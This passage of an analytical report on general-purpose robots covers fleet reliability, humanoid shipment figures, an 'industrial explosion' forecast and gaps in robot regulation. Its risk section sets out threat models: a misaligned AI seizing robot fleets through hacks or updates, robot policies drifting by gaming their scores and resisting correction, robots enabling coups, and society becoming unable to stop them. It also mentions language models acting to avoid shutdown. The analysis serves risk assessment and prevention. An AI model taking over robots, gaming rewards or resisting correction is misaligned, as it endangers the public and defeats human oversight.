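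The number of workers needed could fall a long way before it reached zero. Withholding help is a strong restraint when the operator would have to replace millions of workers, but a much weaker one when a few hundred would be enough, because the operator might find them elsewhere.

### Who repaired the 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a 96-robot run with 19 fault events, one every 22 minutes on average, in which the fleet lost only 8.3 of its 660 robot-hours, or 1.3 per cent, to faults. The 19 events covered 30 separate faults because some had a shared cause. For example, four robots stopped within two minutes because a computer ran out of memory.

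Nineteen of the 30 faults began in computers or the network, and nine in hardware such as joints, batteries and sensors. In the other two, a robot wasn't ready, for example because it was switched off. Half of the hardware faults lasted eight minutes or less, but the longest lasted 72 minutes.

The automatic restarts fixed only software. People still had to repair hardware and put the objects back before a robot could start again. Five faults required a restart of the whole robot, and the team doesn't say who or what performed those restarts. The four robots that lost their computer's memory did not return to work that day.

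The 1.3 per cent figure also excludes the time that working robots spent waiting for people. Outside the lunch break, an average of only 65 of the 96 robots were moving. Of the other 31, about one was stopped by a fault, and most of the rest were presumably waiting for someone to unpack a box.

Hardware faults matter most for self-sufficiency, and one occurred for every 73 hours of robot work. At that rate, a million robots working 20 hours a day would have about 270,000 faults a day. The real rate could be quite different, since nine faults are a small sample. The run also lasted under seven working hours, which is too short to measure how quickly motors and gears wear out.

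### How many robots exist

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That was 9 per cent more than the year before, a rate that doubles the number in about eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, but the total rose by only around 400,000, so roughly 200,000 older ones must have gone out of use. A self-sufficient network would have to replace its worn-out machines before it could grow.

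Most industrial robots do narrow jobs at fixed stations. Humanoids are more relevant to repair and construction because they can, in principle, use tools and buildings designed for people. Humanoids are still a tiny share of all robots, and analysts disagree about how many there are.

The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) counts about 7,000 humanoids for 2025. It includes only robots taller than 140 centimetres that buyers wanted for commercial or professional work. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) reports that the research firm Omdia counted about 13,000, and CGTN (2026) reports that IDC counted about 18,000. Size explains much of the gap. IDC credits AgiBot, the largest maker, with roughly 5,200 humanoids, of which only 1,300 were full-size.

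Shipments then rose very quickly. Estimates for the first half of 2026 range from about 19,100, in TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), to about 25,000, an IDC figure reported in Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış* (2026). Counterpoint Research estimated more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September.

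These figures count robots that makers have shipped, so they are more reliable than targets and forecasts. The Chinese company UBTECH raised its 2026 target for its Walker S factory humanoids to 5,000, but by IDC's count it shipped only about 900 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) reports that Bank of America expected all makers together to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026. By Counterpoint's count, makers shipped 16,000 in the third quarter and would have to ship about 52,000 in the fourth to reach that number. Counterpoint's forecast of just over 50,000 for the year looks much more realistic.

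Few of these humanoids make or repair anything. Counterpoint attributes most of the recent growth to parks, shops and other public places, and AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at one group's theme parks by the end of the year. Factory and warehouse use is mostly still at the trial stage, although Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) describes groups of AgiBot robots on lines that make electronics and car parts. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers were testing humanoids in single or double digits per plant, and that many buyers in 2025 were research institutions or companies collecting training data.

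### The industrial explosion

If robots could do all the work of making robots, their number might grow much faster than we would expect from any of these figures. Davidson and Hadshar call this an industrial explosion. They expect it to follow a rapid rise in AI's intellectual abilities and to be slower than that rise, because a company can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once but needs years to build millions of robots. They describe their paper as a rough research note and divide the process into three stages.

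In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People wear cameras and microphones, and the AI advises each of them instantly and coordinates whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold. Better workers would roughly double it, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. This gain happens only once, because people can work only so fast.

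In the second stage, robots take over physical work, including building robots and factories. In the third, the machines become microscopic. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones, and the note uses animals as a guide to the possible speed. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. This is by far the most speculative stage, because the breeding rate of fruit flies is poor evidence that engineers could design machines that multiply as fast and can also build a power station.

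The main argument for acceleration concerns the second stage. Robots that build robots add to the workforce that builds the next ones, so their number doubles at regular intervals. Experience then shortens the intervals by making robots cheaper to build. If the cost of a robot halves, the same workforce can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Judging by cost records from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles.

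They estimate the first doubling time in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI that can control a robot as well as people control their bodies.

One method compares what factories produce with what they own. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to produce as much value as their buildings and equipment were worth. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster. Davidson and Hadshar ignore the cost of human labour, roughly half the total, arguing that automated factories could make up for it by running day and night.

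The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so one that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But rapid growth would also require new factories, and building them quickly is expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Using cheap AI in place of human designers and managers might bring it back to about one year.

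Both methods therefore give roughly a year, but Davidson and Hadshar also write of "a few years" in the same appendix. The difference matters a great deal. The table shows how long robots would take to grow about 1,000-fold in number. It uses the note's assumptions in a simplified calculation where the growth rate jumps each time costs halve.

| Doublings in number before the growth rate doubles | If the first doubling takes 1 year | If the first doubling takes 3 years |
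|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 6 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years | 16 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 22.5 years |
| Growth rate never rises | 10 years | 30 years |

Recent prices suggest slower learning than the note assumes. According to IDC, the average humanoid sold for $29,600 in the first half of 2026, down from about $37,000 a year earlier, while shipments rose more than fivefold, or about 2.4 doublings. At that rate, the price would halve only after seven or eight doublings. This evidence is weak because it covers a single year, a change in the mix of large and small models could also move the average, and prices can differ from costs.

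A more serious objection is that all these calculations hold only if robots do every job. Suppose they did 99 per cent of the work and the number of human workers stayed the same. Output could grow a hundredfold, which would transform the economy, but after that it could grow only as fast as people joined the workforce or robots learned the remaining jobs.

### Hands and touch

The jobs that remain may be those that need good hands. According to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, an average man can lift at least 20 kilograms in each hand, while two well-known robot hands can lift 9 and 4 kilograms. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, but a hand from Unitree has 94 sensors. Some of these robot hands are old, and strength is probably the easier problem, since a robot can use a different gripper for heavy loads.

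Rodney Brooks, who helped write the 1989 plan for small planetary rovers, raised a deeper objection in a 2025 essay. According to the moderator of Cotra and Lee's conversation, Brooks argues that robots lack the sensors even to record the touch signals that guide human hands. If so, recording more demonstrations won't capture the missing information. The usual reply is that robots can use different senses, just as self-driving cars use laser scanners and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

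Results from 2026 show that robots can do more without touch than this objection suggests. The policies in *Learning from Fleet Experience* received only images from three cameras and the positions of the robot's joints and grippers, but they plugged in chargers and folded shirts in more than 97 per cent of trials. Six people who operated the same robots by remote control packed the phone box in only 75 per cent of trials on average, with individual rates from 25 to 95 per cent. On that task, better control of the existing hardware made a large difference.

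However, each policy had learned one task at a prepared table, and the language models that controlled a humanoid in November struggled most with its hands. Repair work is probably harder than either test, because a technician often has to feel for a bolt or loose cable hidden from cameras.

Of AgiBot's five tasks, placing and tightening two screws was the most like a repair. It also had the lowest final success rate, at 93.3 per cent. If replacing a motor took ten steps of that difficulty and the robot couldn't retry any of them, the repair would succeed about half the time. Engineers could make the repair easier by designing motors that slide out in one piece. Operators would want robots with such motors anyway, because human technicians could repair them more cheaply.

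Better hands will also take time to develop. Inference Magazine describes work on artificial muscles and on electronic skin that senses force. AI can suggest materials and layouts, but simulation is a poor substitute for testing how a new skin holds up to a month of hard use. A reader of the article replied that very capable AI could operate existing robots, as people learn to do within hours. That would let robots do many more jobs, but it wouldn't make fragile hands last longer.

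### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when AI could do without people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within 20 years, has a median estimate of 50 years, and sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

They disagree first about what holds humanoids back. Cotra thinks the main problem is their control software. If that is right, better AI could make many existing robots useful fairly suddenly. Lee thinks the bodies are also far too fragile and expensive. A robot whose elbow motor fails every week is not worth buying, however clever its software. He thinks the job would require 100 million or more durable robots, and he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with human abilities to that many.

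Lee's pessimism comes partly from experience. He once wrote that Starship's pavement delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere, because they worked well and needed no breakthrough. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still not everywhere. He suspects repairs, human labour and thin profits held them back.

Cotra expects stronger incentives to automate in the industries that matter most to AI. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, can't expand fast enough to meet the demand she foresees, so automating its factories could be very profitable. Lee doubts that TSMC's workers are the bottleneck. He expects that machines already do most of the routine work and that people deal with whatever goes wrong.

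Those people have tacit knowledge, the kind that workers learn on the job and never write down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry vanishes, leaving only the machines and textbooks. Restarting the factories might take the rest of humanity decades, because nobody would know which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge because it is valuable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

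Her first reply is convincing for chip factories but less so for the thousands of suppliers further up the chain. Nobody has much reason to train a robot for an obscure job that employs twelve people, yet a self-sufficient network might need that job done. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill such gaps, so her forecast depends heavily on robots learning unfamiliar work quickly, which they would also need to do for repairs.

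Both say what would change their minds. Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids made each year and progress in general-purpose robot control, and she would delay her forecast for robots if that progress stalled. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, and above all their cost and how easily people can repair them. He says a rapid rise in numbers would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good.

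Robot numbers have now begun to rise, and robot control has clearly not stalled, so the evidence from 2026 should move Lee somewhat towards Cotra's view. But he also expected companies to keep choosing specialised machines and have people do the last few per cent of the work, and factories still mostly do this. Robots that greet visitors at a theme park provide little evidence about whether robots could keep a chip factory running. Shipment counts also don't measure how long each robot works between repairs, which is the figure Lee would most need to see.

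Cotra would also like someone to count how many people every step in the chain that supports AI still needs, from mines to power plants. Repeating the count every year would show how quickly that number is falling and which jobs still give people the power to withhold their help.

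## Would such a network make a catastrophe more likely?

Robot networks have blocked roads, delayed an ambulance and stranded passengers, but none has come close to causing a catastrophe, which here means deaths on the scale of a major war or people permanently losing the power to decide their own future. Without past cases, nobody can calculate the risk as an insurer would, so there are only arguments, each as strong as its weakest premise. Four of them need separate treatment, because a reader could reject one and still have good reason to accept another.

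### A hostile AI takes command of the robots

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. It might run on servers and have no robots of its own. The argument is that it could take other people's:

1. Millions of robots that can do many kinds of physical work are in use, some of them near ports, power stations and other vital sites.
2. Their owners or makers can change remotely what they do, by updating their software or connecting them to a different model.
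3. A misaligned AI gets this remote access, either by breaking in or because people have given it the job of running the robots.
4. It commands enough robots for long enough to do harm that people can't undo.

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) describe such a catastrophe in detail. They warn that capable robots may be "one software update or hack away" from serving an attacker, who could be a hostile state or an AI. In their example, ground robots and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Driverless vehicles block the highways to keep emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container traffic. Repairs could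 be slow because robots might have replaced many of the people who knew how to do the work.

The harm depends heavily on the type of robot. A hijacked vacuum cleaner can do very little damage, while a hijacked humanoid with good hands could do much of what a person can. Vermeer and colleagues therefore consider general-purpose robots more dangerous than specialised ones. They also expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings.

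The first premise is not yet true of general-purpose robots, but their makers are working hard to change that. The second is already true of many robots, as the flaws in Unitree's machines showed. The third depends on how well developers align and secure their best AI systems, which is disputed far beyond robotics.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Robots come from many makers and run different software, so an attacker would need either many separate flaws or one that the robots share. Robots also need charging, so although the attack on the ports might take an hour and kill a great many people, survivors could then cut the power to the chargers. For a permanent takeover, the AI would have to keep its robots powered and repaired while people tried to stop it, and robots are still far from being able to maintain themselves.

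### The robots' own goals drift

Another argument, the closest of the four to the hospital fleet scenario, does not depend on a hostile AI from outside or on human plotters.

1. Robots keep learning from their own work, and people check less and less of what they learn.
2. Some of what they learn improves their scores without serving the purpose behind the scores.
3. Because the robots share what they learn and adapt to each other, these habits reinforce one another.
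4. The habits grow into a lasting aim, which the network pursues even when people try to correct it.
5. The network controls enough of the physical world to do catastrophic harm.

The first three premises describe fairly ordinary problems. Suppose the hospital scores its fleet on deliveries per hour. One robot leaves an empty trolley at the entrance to a corridor by chance, patients turn back, and the robot gets through faster. The learner copies the habit to every robot. Other robots then learn routes that work only when the corridors are empty, so removing the trolleys would now slow the whole fleet. Patients can't get through, even though no robot has the goal of keeping them out. Something similar happened on a small scale in experiments by Floreano and colleagues, where competing robots evolved misleading light signals that nobody had planned.

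The argument is weakest at the fourth premise. In the example, a nurse would complain, and an engineer would delete the recordings and restore an older policy. The robots would do nothing to prevent this, because their policy reproduces movements that worked before and does not include a plan for the corridor that the correction would disrupt.

Today's fleets mostly learn narrow tasks and get their updates from a central server, so several things would have to change before they could drift in this way. The robots would need to plan over days or weeks, not just the few minutes it takes to pack a box. Their training would have to reward results for the whole fleet, so that a robot could increase its reward by influencing other robots and people. Habits would have to spread from robot to robot without passing through a central update that people can test and withdraw. And something would have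 to make the robots resist correction.

Language models could supply some of these missing pieces. They can already plan a robot's work, and in the humanoid test by Artificial Analysis they kept notes for later attempts. If robots could pass such notes directly to each other, a bad habit might survive a rollback of the policy because it would still be in the notes. In tests, some language models have also acted to avoid being switched off, though researchers dispute why. So a fleet run by language models is closer to this danger than one that runs a narrow policy for packing boxes. But no known fleet combines all these features, and an operator can fairly easily avoid direct sharing between robots by sending every note through a server where people can inspect it.

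### Robots in place of soldiers

Robots that do exactly as they are told could also help cause a catastrophe, if the wrong people give the orders.

1. Taking or keeping power by force requires the cooperation of many people, and some of them may refuse.
2. Robots can do those people's work.
3. The robots carry out orders that a person would have refused.
4. A small group gains control of the robots before anyone can stop it.

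Alt and colleagues argue that automating an army could reduce the number of people who must agree to a coup from thousands to a few at the top. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has similarly warned that a single leader could in theory command 10 million autonomous drones, whereas human soldiers can question an unlawful order (Business Today, 2026). According to The Decoder, his main concern about such weapons in a January essay was having too few "fingers on the button". It also notes that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, and that the company had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

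The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse to take part. Suppose a plot fails if even one participant refuses and raises the alarm, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. A plot that needs ten people succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, while one that needs 1,000 succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Real coups can survive some refusals, and soldiers often wait to see what others do, so the true difference is smaller, though probably still large.

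For now, the second premise is the weakest. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* reports that even a very small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it follows a preset path. At that rate, 10 million drones would need up to 60 million people. If one person could look after 100 drones, including repairs, the force would still need 100,000 people, who might refuse. The number would fall to 1,000 only if each person could look after 10,000 drones. Ruling a country also takes work that can't be done by attacking from the air, such as searching buildings, guarding prisoners and keeping the water running, and most of it requires hands.

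Better engineering increases the danger of a coup, because plotters also want reliable and obedient robots. Developers could train military robots to refuse unlawful orders, but someone would have to decide what counts as unlawful, and a lawful government might find the robots harder to command. A coup could also endanger the plotters themselves. Once they had replaced the people who might have refused their orders, few people would be left to keep the AI in check, which could give a misaligned system the chance to take power.

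### What armies use now

The swarms in combat today are small. The Straits Times describes a system from the Ukrainian company Swarmer that had its first reported success in September 2025, with one operator in charge of a scout drone and two bombers. The operator uses the scout to find a target, which the bombers then attack automatically. Swarmer has tested groups of up to 25 drones. Another Ukrainian system, Pasika, lets drones find their own way to an area and circle there, in radio contact with each other, until the operator tells them which targets to strike.

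Larger or more varied groups are mostly still in trials. Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, has given the army a test swarm of eight aircraft, which soldiers have used in eight weeks of experiments. At an exercise in Lithuania with nearly 1,000 personnel, American and allied soldiers sometimes flew tens of drones at a time, according to Military Times' *No sound of silence* (2026). DroneXL (2026) reports that China's military has demonstrated one operator controlling 200 drones, though a demonstration doesn't show how they would perform in battle. The Pentagon is developing software to let one operator command a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles, according to a statement quoted in Sputnik's *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026).

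Armies have a reason to loosen human control over their robots that hospitals and warehouses don't have. An enemy can jam a drone's radio link so that the pilot's commands don't arrive. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes an intense cat-and-mouse game between drone operators and those who jam them. Jamming is much less effective against a drone that can finish its mission alone, or a group of drones that can coordinate without a distant commander.

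GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, describes a test by the American companies L3Harris and Shield AI in which a group of drones found an unknown radio source, classified it and shared the data. The software then sent the drones that followed around the danger without a command from the ground. The test took place under controlled conditions and used no weapons. Russia's V2U attack drones coordinate by sight, using wings of different colours. If the red drone has the most important target and misses, the orange one behind it takes over. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may go out of turn and lead the drones behind it to do the same.

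Jamming also undermines permission leases, one of the best ways to stop a fleet, because an enemy could disable a whole swarm by blocking the renewals. Commanders therefore have a strong reason to want drones that keep going when they lose contact, but this would make a malfunctioning swarm hard to recall. A small drone's battery still limits how long it can fly. Some drones avoid jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands, though the cable limits their range and would be awkward for a large group.

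### People can't afford to stop

In the fourth argument the robots need not be hostile, and nobody need misuse them:

1. Robots take over work that a society can't do without.
2. The workers, skills and buildings needed to do it by hand disappear.
3. The robots turn out to do serious harm, or to serve purposes that most people reject.
4. Whenever people consider stopping them, stopping looks worse than carrying on for a little longer.
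5. The harm adds up to a catastrophe.

Alt and colleagues call this process physical gradual disempowerment. They also expect the wealth from robots to go to a few very large companies, because running a fleet takes factories, supply chains and repair services as well as software. Those companies would then have the means and the motive to resist a shutdown.

Sensible short-term decisions can produce a bad long-term result. Suppose the hospital's robots cause $2 million of harm a year, and going back to human porters would cost $10 million. A manager who looks four years ahead keeps the robots, because four more years of harm would cost only $8 million. Meanwhile the last porters retire, and the cost of going back rises by $2 million a year. After ten years the hospital has suffered $20 million of harm and would have to pay $30 million to go back. A new manager who looks four years ahead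 will also keep the robots.

The first two premises are the best supported in any of the four arguments, since warehouses and ports have already been through much of this change. The last premise is doubtful, because modern societies can't switch off their electricity grids either, and that dependence has not destroyed them. A sudden disaster would also make people far more willing to accept the losses from stopping. The danger is greatest if the harm is slow or hard to trace to the robots. Even if dependence never causes a catastrophe by itself, it weakens the main defence against the other three dangers, which is to turn the robots off.

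### How much risk do robots add?

A convincing story in which robots help cause a catastrophe doesn't show that they make one more likely, because the same AI or the same plotters might have succeeded without them. A 2026 forum post, *Do general-purpose robots meaningfully increase ASI takeover risk?*, raised this problem, and its author had found "scarcely anything" on it. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had argued that AI could take over without general-purpose robots, but had not asked how much such robots would add to the risk. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, the original version of a Coefficient Giving research note, lists the RAND paper as one of the few on the strategic implications of robotics, but that paper doesn't estimate the added risk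 either.

The argument that robots would add greatly to the risk is that they would let AI systems do physical harm without people's cooperation. Coefficient Giving points out that AI systems can otherwise do such harm mostly through people, and that the most dangerous actions need several people to agree. Even a few robots might be enough if they could run a biological laboratory or attack world leaders.

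Robots could also make a takeover last. In Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, Ajeya Cotra writes that AI would have to be self-sufficient before it killed everyone, or it would destroy itself too. But she finds it plausible that AI could take over and stay in control while people still did key physical work. Coefficient Giving credits her with a stronger view, that no takeover could last unless AI could sustain itself.

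Robots that people have already built may matter most because they would save an AI from building its own. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an older forum post, argues that other countries would notice a hostile AI building a robot economy and attack it before it was ready. One exception it allows is a world where every household already owns a robot. In that world, people would already have done the most visible part of the preparation in public, for ordinary commercial reasons.

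On the opposing view, a very capable AI would have plenty of other options. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* estimates that the developer of the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year on the computing power used to train it. Those copies could earn money, break into computer systems, and persuade or threaten people into renting them buildings and servers. They could have robots built later. In his conversation with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee accepted that an AI could in theory run a society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. He thought this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do all the work, though he hoped nobody would put up with it. Cotra suggested that AI might skip ordinary robots and direct laboratory work on tiny machines that copy themselves.

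Sceptics can also argue that the robots may be more a result of a takeover than its cause. Nobody gets a million armed robots without factories, money and the protection of a state, so whoever commands them may have held great power already. This is a good objection to stories in which a few plotters build an army from nothing. It is weaker against the case of a president who already commands an automated army and wants to stay in office illegally.

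Much of this disagreement comes down to how easily an AI could succeed by other means. Suppose an AI tries to take over, and that using robots would work 20 per cent of the time, independently of anything else it tries. These figures are invented:

| Chance of success without robots | Chance with robots | Added by robots |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 19 percentage points |
| 50% | 60% | 10 percentage points |
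| 95% | 96% | 1 percentage point |

Robots make little difference if the AI is so capable that it would almost certainly win without them. They matter most for weaker systems, and the first dangerous AI systems are likely to be weaker than later ones. The effect may also be larger than the table shows, because an AI might act with a 24 per cent chance of success but not with a 5 per cent chance. The case for taking robots seriously is therefore stronger than the sceptics allow, although nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth.

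Some writers on the safety of physical AI take a position in between. They note that a robot's failure is usually local, such as one injury or one crash, but that the danger grows with the number of robots sharing a policy. This fits the record so far, and with enough robots even a simple mistake could be disastrous. If a faulty update made a million care robots let go at once while one in a hundred was lifting somebody, ten thousand people would fall in the same minute, and there might not be enough ambulances for them. This could happen without any AI having a harmful goal, and releasing the update in stages would probably prevent it.

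### What would change a fair reader's mind

The most useful evidence would show whether an AI would struggle to get people to do physical work for it. Researchers could have an AI system complete a harmless but complicated physical project, such as equipping a small laboratory, by hiring people who don't know what it is for. If the people did the work without asking questions, robots would add little. If they kept asking what the project was for, or refused to continue, the need for human cooperation would be a real barrier that robots would remove. Coefficient Giving notes that a few people have already tried to carry out what they took to be an AI's wishes, after coming to believe it was sentient. Persuading a few people is much easier than organising a long project with many, so these cases don't show whether an AI could do the latter.

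A security exercise could test whether an AI can take over other people's robots by letting it attack fleets from several makers while their operators try to regain control. An AI that held most of the robots for a day would be far more worrying than one that lost them in ten minutes. A warning sign of drift would be a habit that spread between robots without a central update and came back after engineers had removed it. If fleets run by language models worked for years without such a habit appearing, there would be less reason to worry about drift.

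The main indicator of the risk of a coup is how many people an armed force needs for each robot, counting mechanics and supply staff as well as operators. A swarm of 200 drones with one operator and 100 mechanics still depends on 101 people. Hospitals, ports and power companies could measure their dependence on robots by stopping the robots for a day and reporting how much of the work people still managed. If people managed less every year, or the organizations no longer dared to run the test, that would be strong evidence that stopping the robots was becoming impractical.

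## Do laws and safety standards cover whole fleets?

Most safety rules for robots cover a single machine when its maker sells it. An inspector could find that each of the invented hospital's 200 robots brakes for people and holds its load securely, yet together the robots could still fill both lifts during a fire. They may also be running a different policy a month after the inspection. The table shows how far the main rules address these two problems.

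| Rule | One machine or a group? | Learning after sale | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Single robots and robot cells | Hardly addressed | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Single robots that must balance | Not settled | In preparation |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Single machines, and groups that work as one | Covered, most strictly where it affects safety functions | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
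| EU AI Act | Single AI systems | Covered | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| China's 2026 standard system | Priorities for the whole field | Left to individual standards | Released in February 2026 |
| US drone identification rules | Each drone | Not covered | In force |

### Standards for industrial robots

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the whole installation, so a company that puts three arms around a conveyor has to assess them together. According to Perlo and colleagues, the 2025 revision covers risk assessment, controls, stopping functions and the certification of safe designs. Assessing the whole installation suits a fenced cell, where engineers know beforehand which machines will work near each other, but a fleet that roams a hospital has no such boundary. Perlo and colleagues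 also find that even recent updates to robot standards don't cover highly autonomous robots that can reason about their work.

Robots that must balance need different rules, because cutting their power makes them fall. In May 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) announced plans for a humanoid standard, ISO 25785-1. It is meant for industrial robots that stay upright only through active control, and it should help define what counts as a safe stop for them. A standard for single robots can't determine whether fifty could sit down at once without blocking the exits, because that depends on the building.

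ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the EU, a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard gets a legal presumption that its machine complies with the law. When a standard is late, manufacturers lose the easiest way to prove compliance.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to a law for robot fleets. It replaces a directive from 2006 and has no transition period, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). It covers the hospital's robots, but not robotaxis, weapons or machines designed specifically for military or police use.

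Under the final text, published by the Council of the EU, several machines count as one if they serve the same purpose and their controls make them "function as an integral whole". Warehouse robots with a central coordinator might well qualify. Hospital robots that run separate errands probably don't. Household robots in different homes almost certainly don't, because sharing a policy doesn't make them a single machine in law, even though it can make them all fail together.

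Some of the requirements still help with fleets. European machinery law has long required that, when machines are designed to work together, a stop control can also halt related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. Losing a network connection must not create a hazard, make a robot drop its load or prevent it from stopping once it has received the order. But a robot can meet all these conditions and still stop in front of a fire door. The rule on lost connections also doesn't help if the order to stop never arrives.

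The regulation provides for a human supervisor of autonomous mobile machines. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from the European farm machinery association, explains that the robot must send the supervisor information and alerts, and that the supervisor can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. This lets people intervene with each robot, but it doesn't specify how many robots one supervisor may oversee.

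The regulation does address learning after sale. According to CEMA, the risk assessment must take into account how a machine will behave once its logic has evolved. Gowling WLG adds that the machine must stay within defined limits however its behaviour changes. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an independent body must assess. One is safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour, and another is machines with such components built in.

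These two categories apply only when the learning system performs a safety function. A policy that recognises people and stops the robot would need independent assessment, but one that only decides how to stack linen would not.

The law covers updates less well. A change to a machine after sale counts as a "substantial modification" only if, among other conditions, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. A company that plans to send its robots a new policy every night could argue that none of these updates qualifies. Its original risk assessment should have covered them, but nobody can describe in advance everything a fleet will learn.

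### The EU AI Act and a gap until 2028

The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems include keeping records, allowing human oversight and reporting serious incidents. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, for AI in regulated products.

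The same amendment took machinery out of the part of the Act that applies directly to products. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Lawmakers moved no other sector. In April, the Council of the EU (2026) had warned that removing whole sectors this way would largely exempt them from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future.

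Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the result a "two-year limbo". Its example is a forklift that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognise a person, and that keeps no record of why. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks, replies that lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties and that the general safety requirements still apply in full.

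Most of the delay for machinery comes from the general postponement, since AI in other products won't face the high-risk duties before August 2028 either. Moving machinery to separate rules matters more if the Commission misses its deadline, because the AI Act's duties would then start for other products while machinery had no equivalent.

The amendment also leaves it unclear whether central coordinators count as safety components. It defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An explanatory passage excludes systems that only optimise performance or efficiency. A company could describe its traffic software as a way to save time, even though a fault could send robots into an occupied corridor. The second half of the definition should cover that case, but a manufacturer and a regulator could easily disagree.

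The amendment also clarifies a grace period for products that remain directly under the Act. If a maker lawfully sells one unit before the duties start, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. One early sale could exempt thousands of later robots. Regulators will have to decide whether retraining a robot's control policy counts as a significant design change. If they decide it does, makers would have a reason to stop improving old models.

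### China and the United States

China's 2026 standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body, sets priorities in six areas. Liu (2026) points out in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that the standards don't require companies to report regularly where they use such robots. China has gone further with cars. Perlo and colleagues describe rules on remote software updates for autonomous vehicles. Officials introduced these rules because an update can contain bugs or conceal a defect. The freeze on robotaxi licences after the Wuhan stoppage also meant one fleet's failure affected the whole industry.

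American rules that could serve as models mostly concern vehicles and drones. Federal law requires drones to broadcast their identity, location and altitude. AV STEP, a proposed federal programme, would require approved makers of self-driving cars to share details of how they develop, test and oversee the cars. Perlo and colleagues say it is unclear which agency would run a similar scheme for other robots. Waymo gave California's utilities regulator a detailed account of the San Francisco blackout. That account covered a whole fleet, but the regulator doesn't oversee other kinds of robots, such as a hospital's delivery robots.

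### Why learned policies are hard to certify

Traditional certification starts with a description of what a machine should do. Engineers list what could go wrong, add safeguards and test them, and an assessor checks the result. If the design stays the same, the certificate for one machine is good evidence about the next thousand.

A learned policy has no complete description to check. Perlo and colleagues note that developers increasingly have to rely on statistics instead, by showing that a robot behaves safely again and again. Suppose a policy has a chance *p* of a dangerous failure on each attempt, independently of other attempts. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs this many attempts without a failure:

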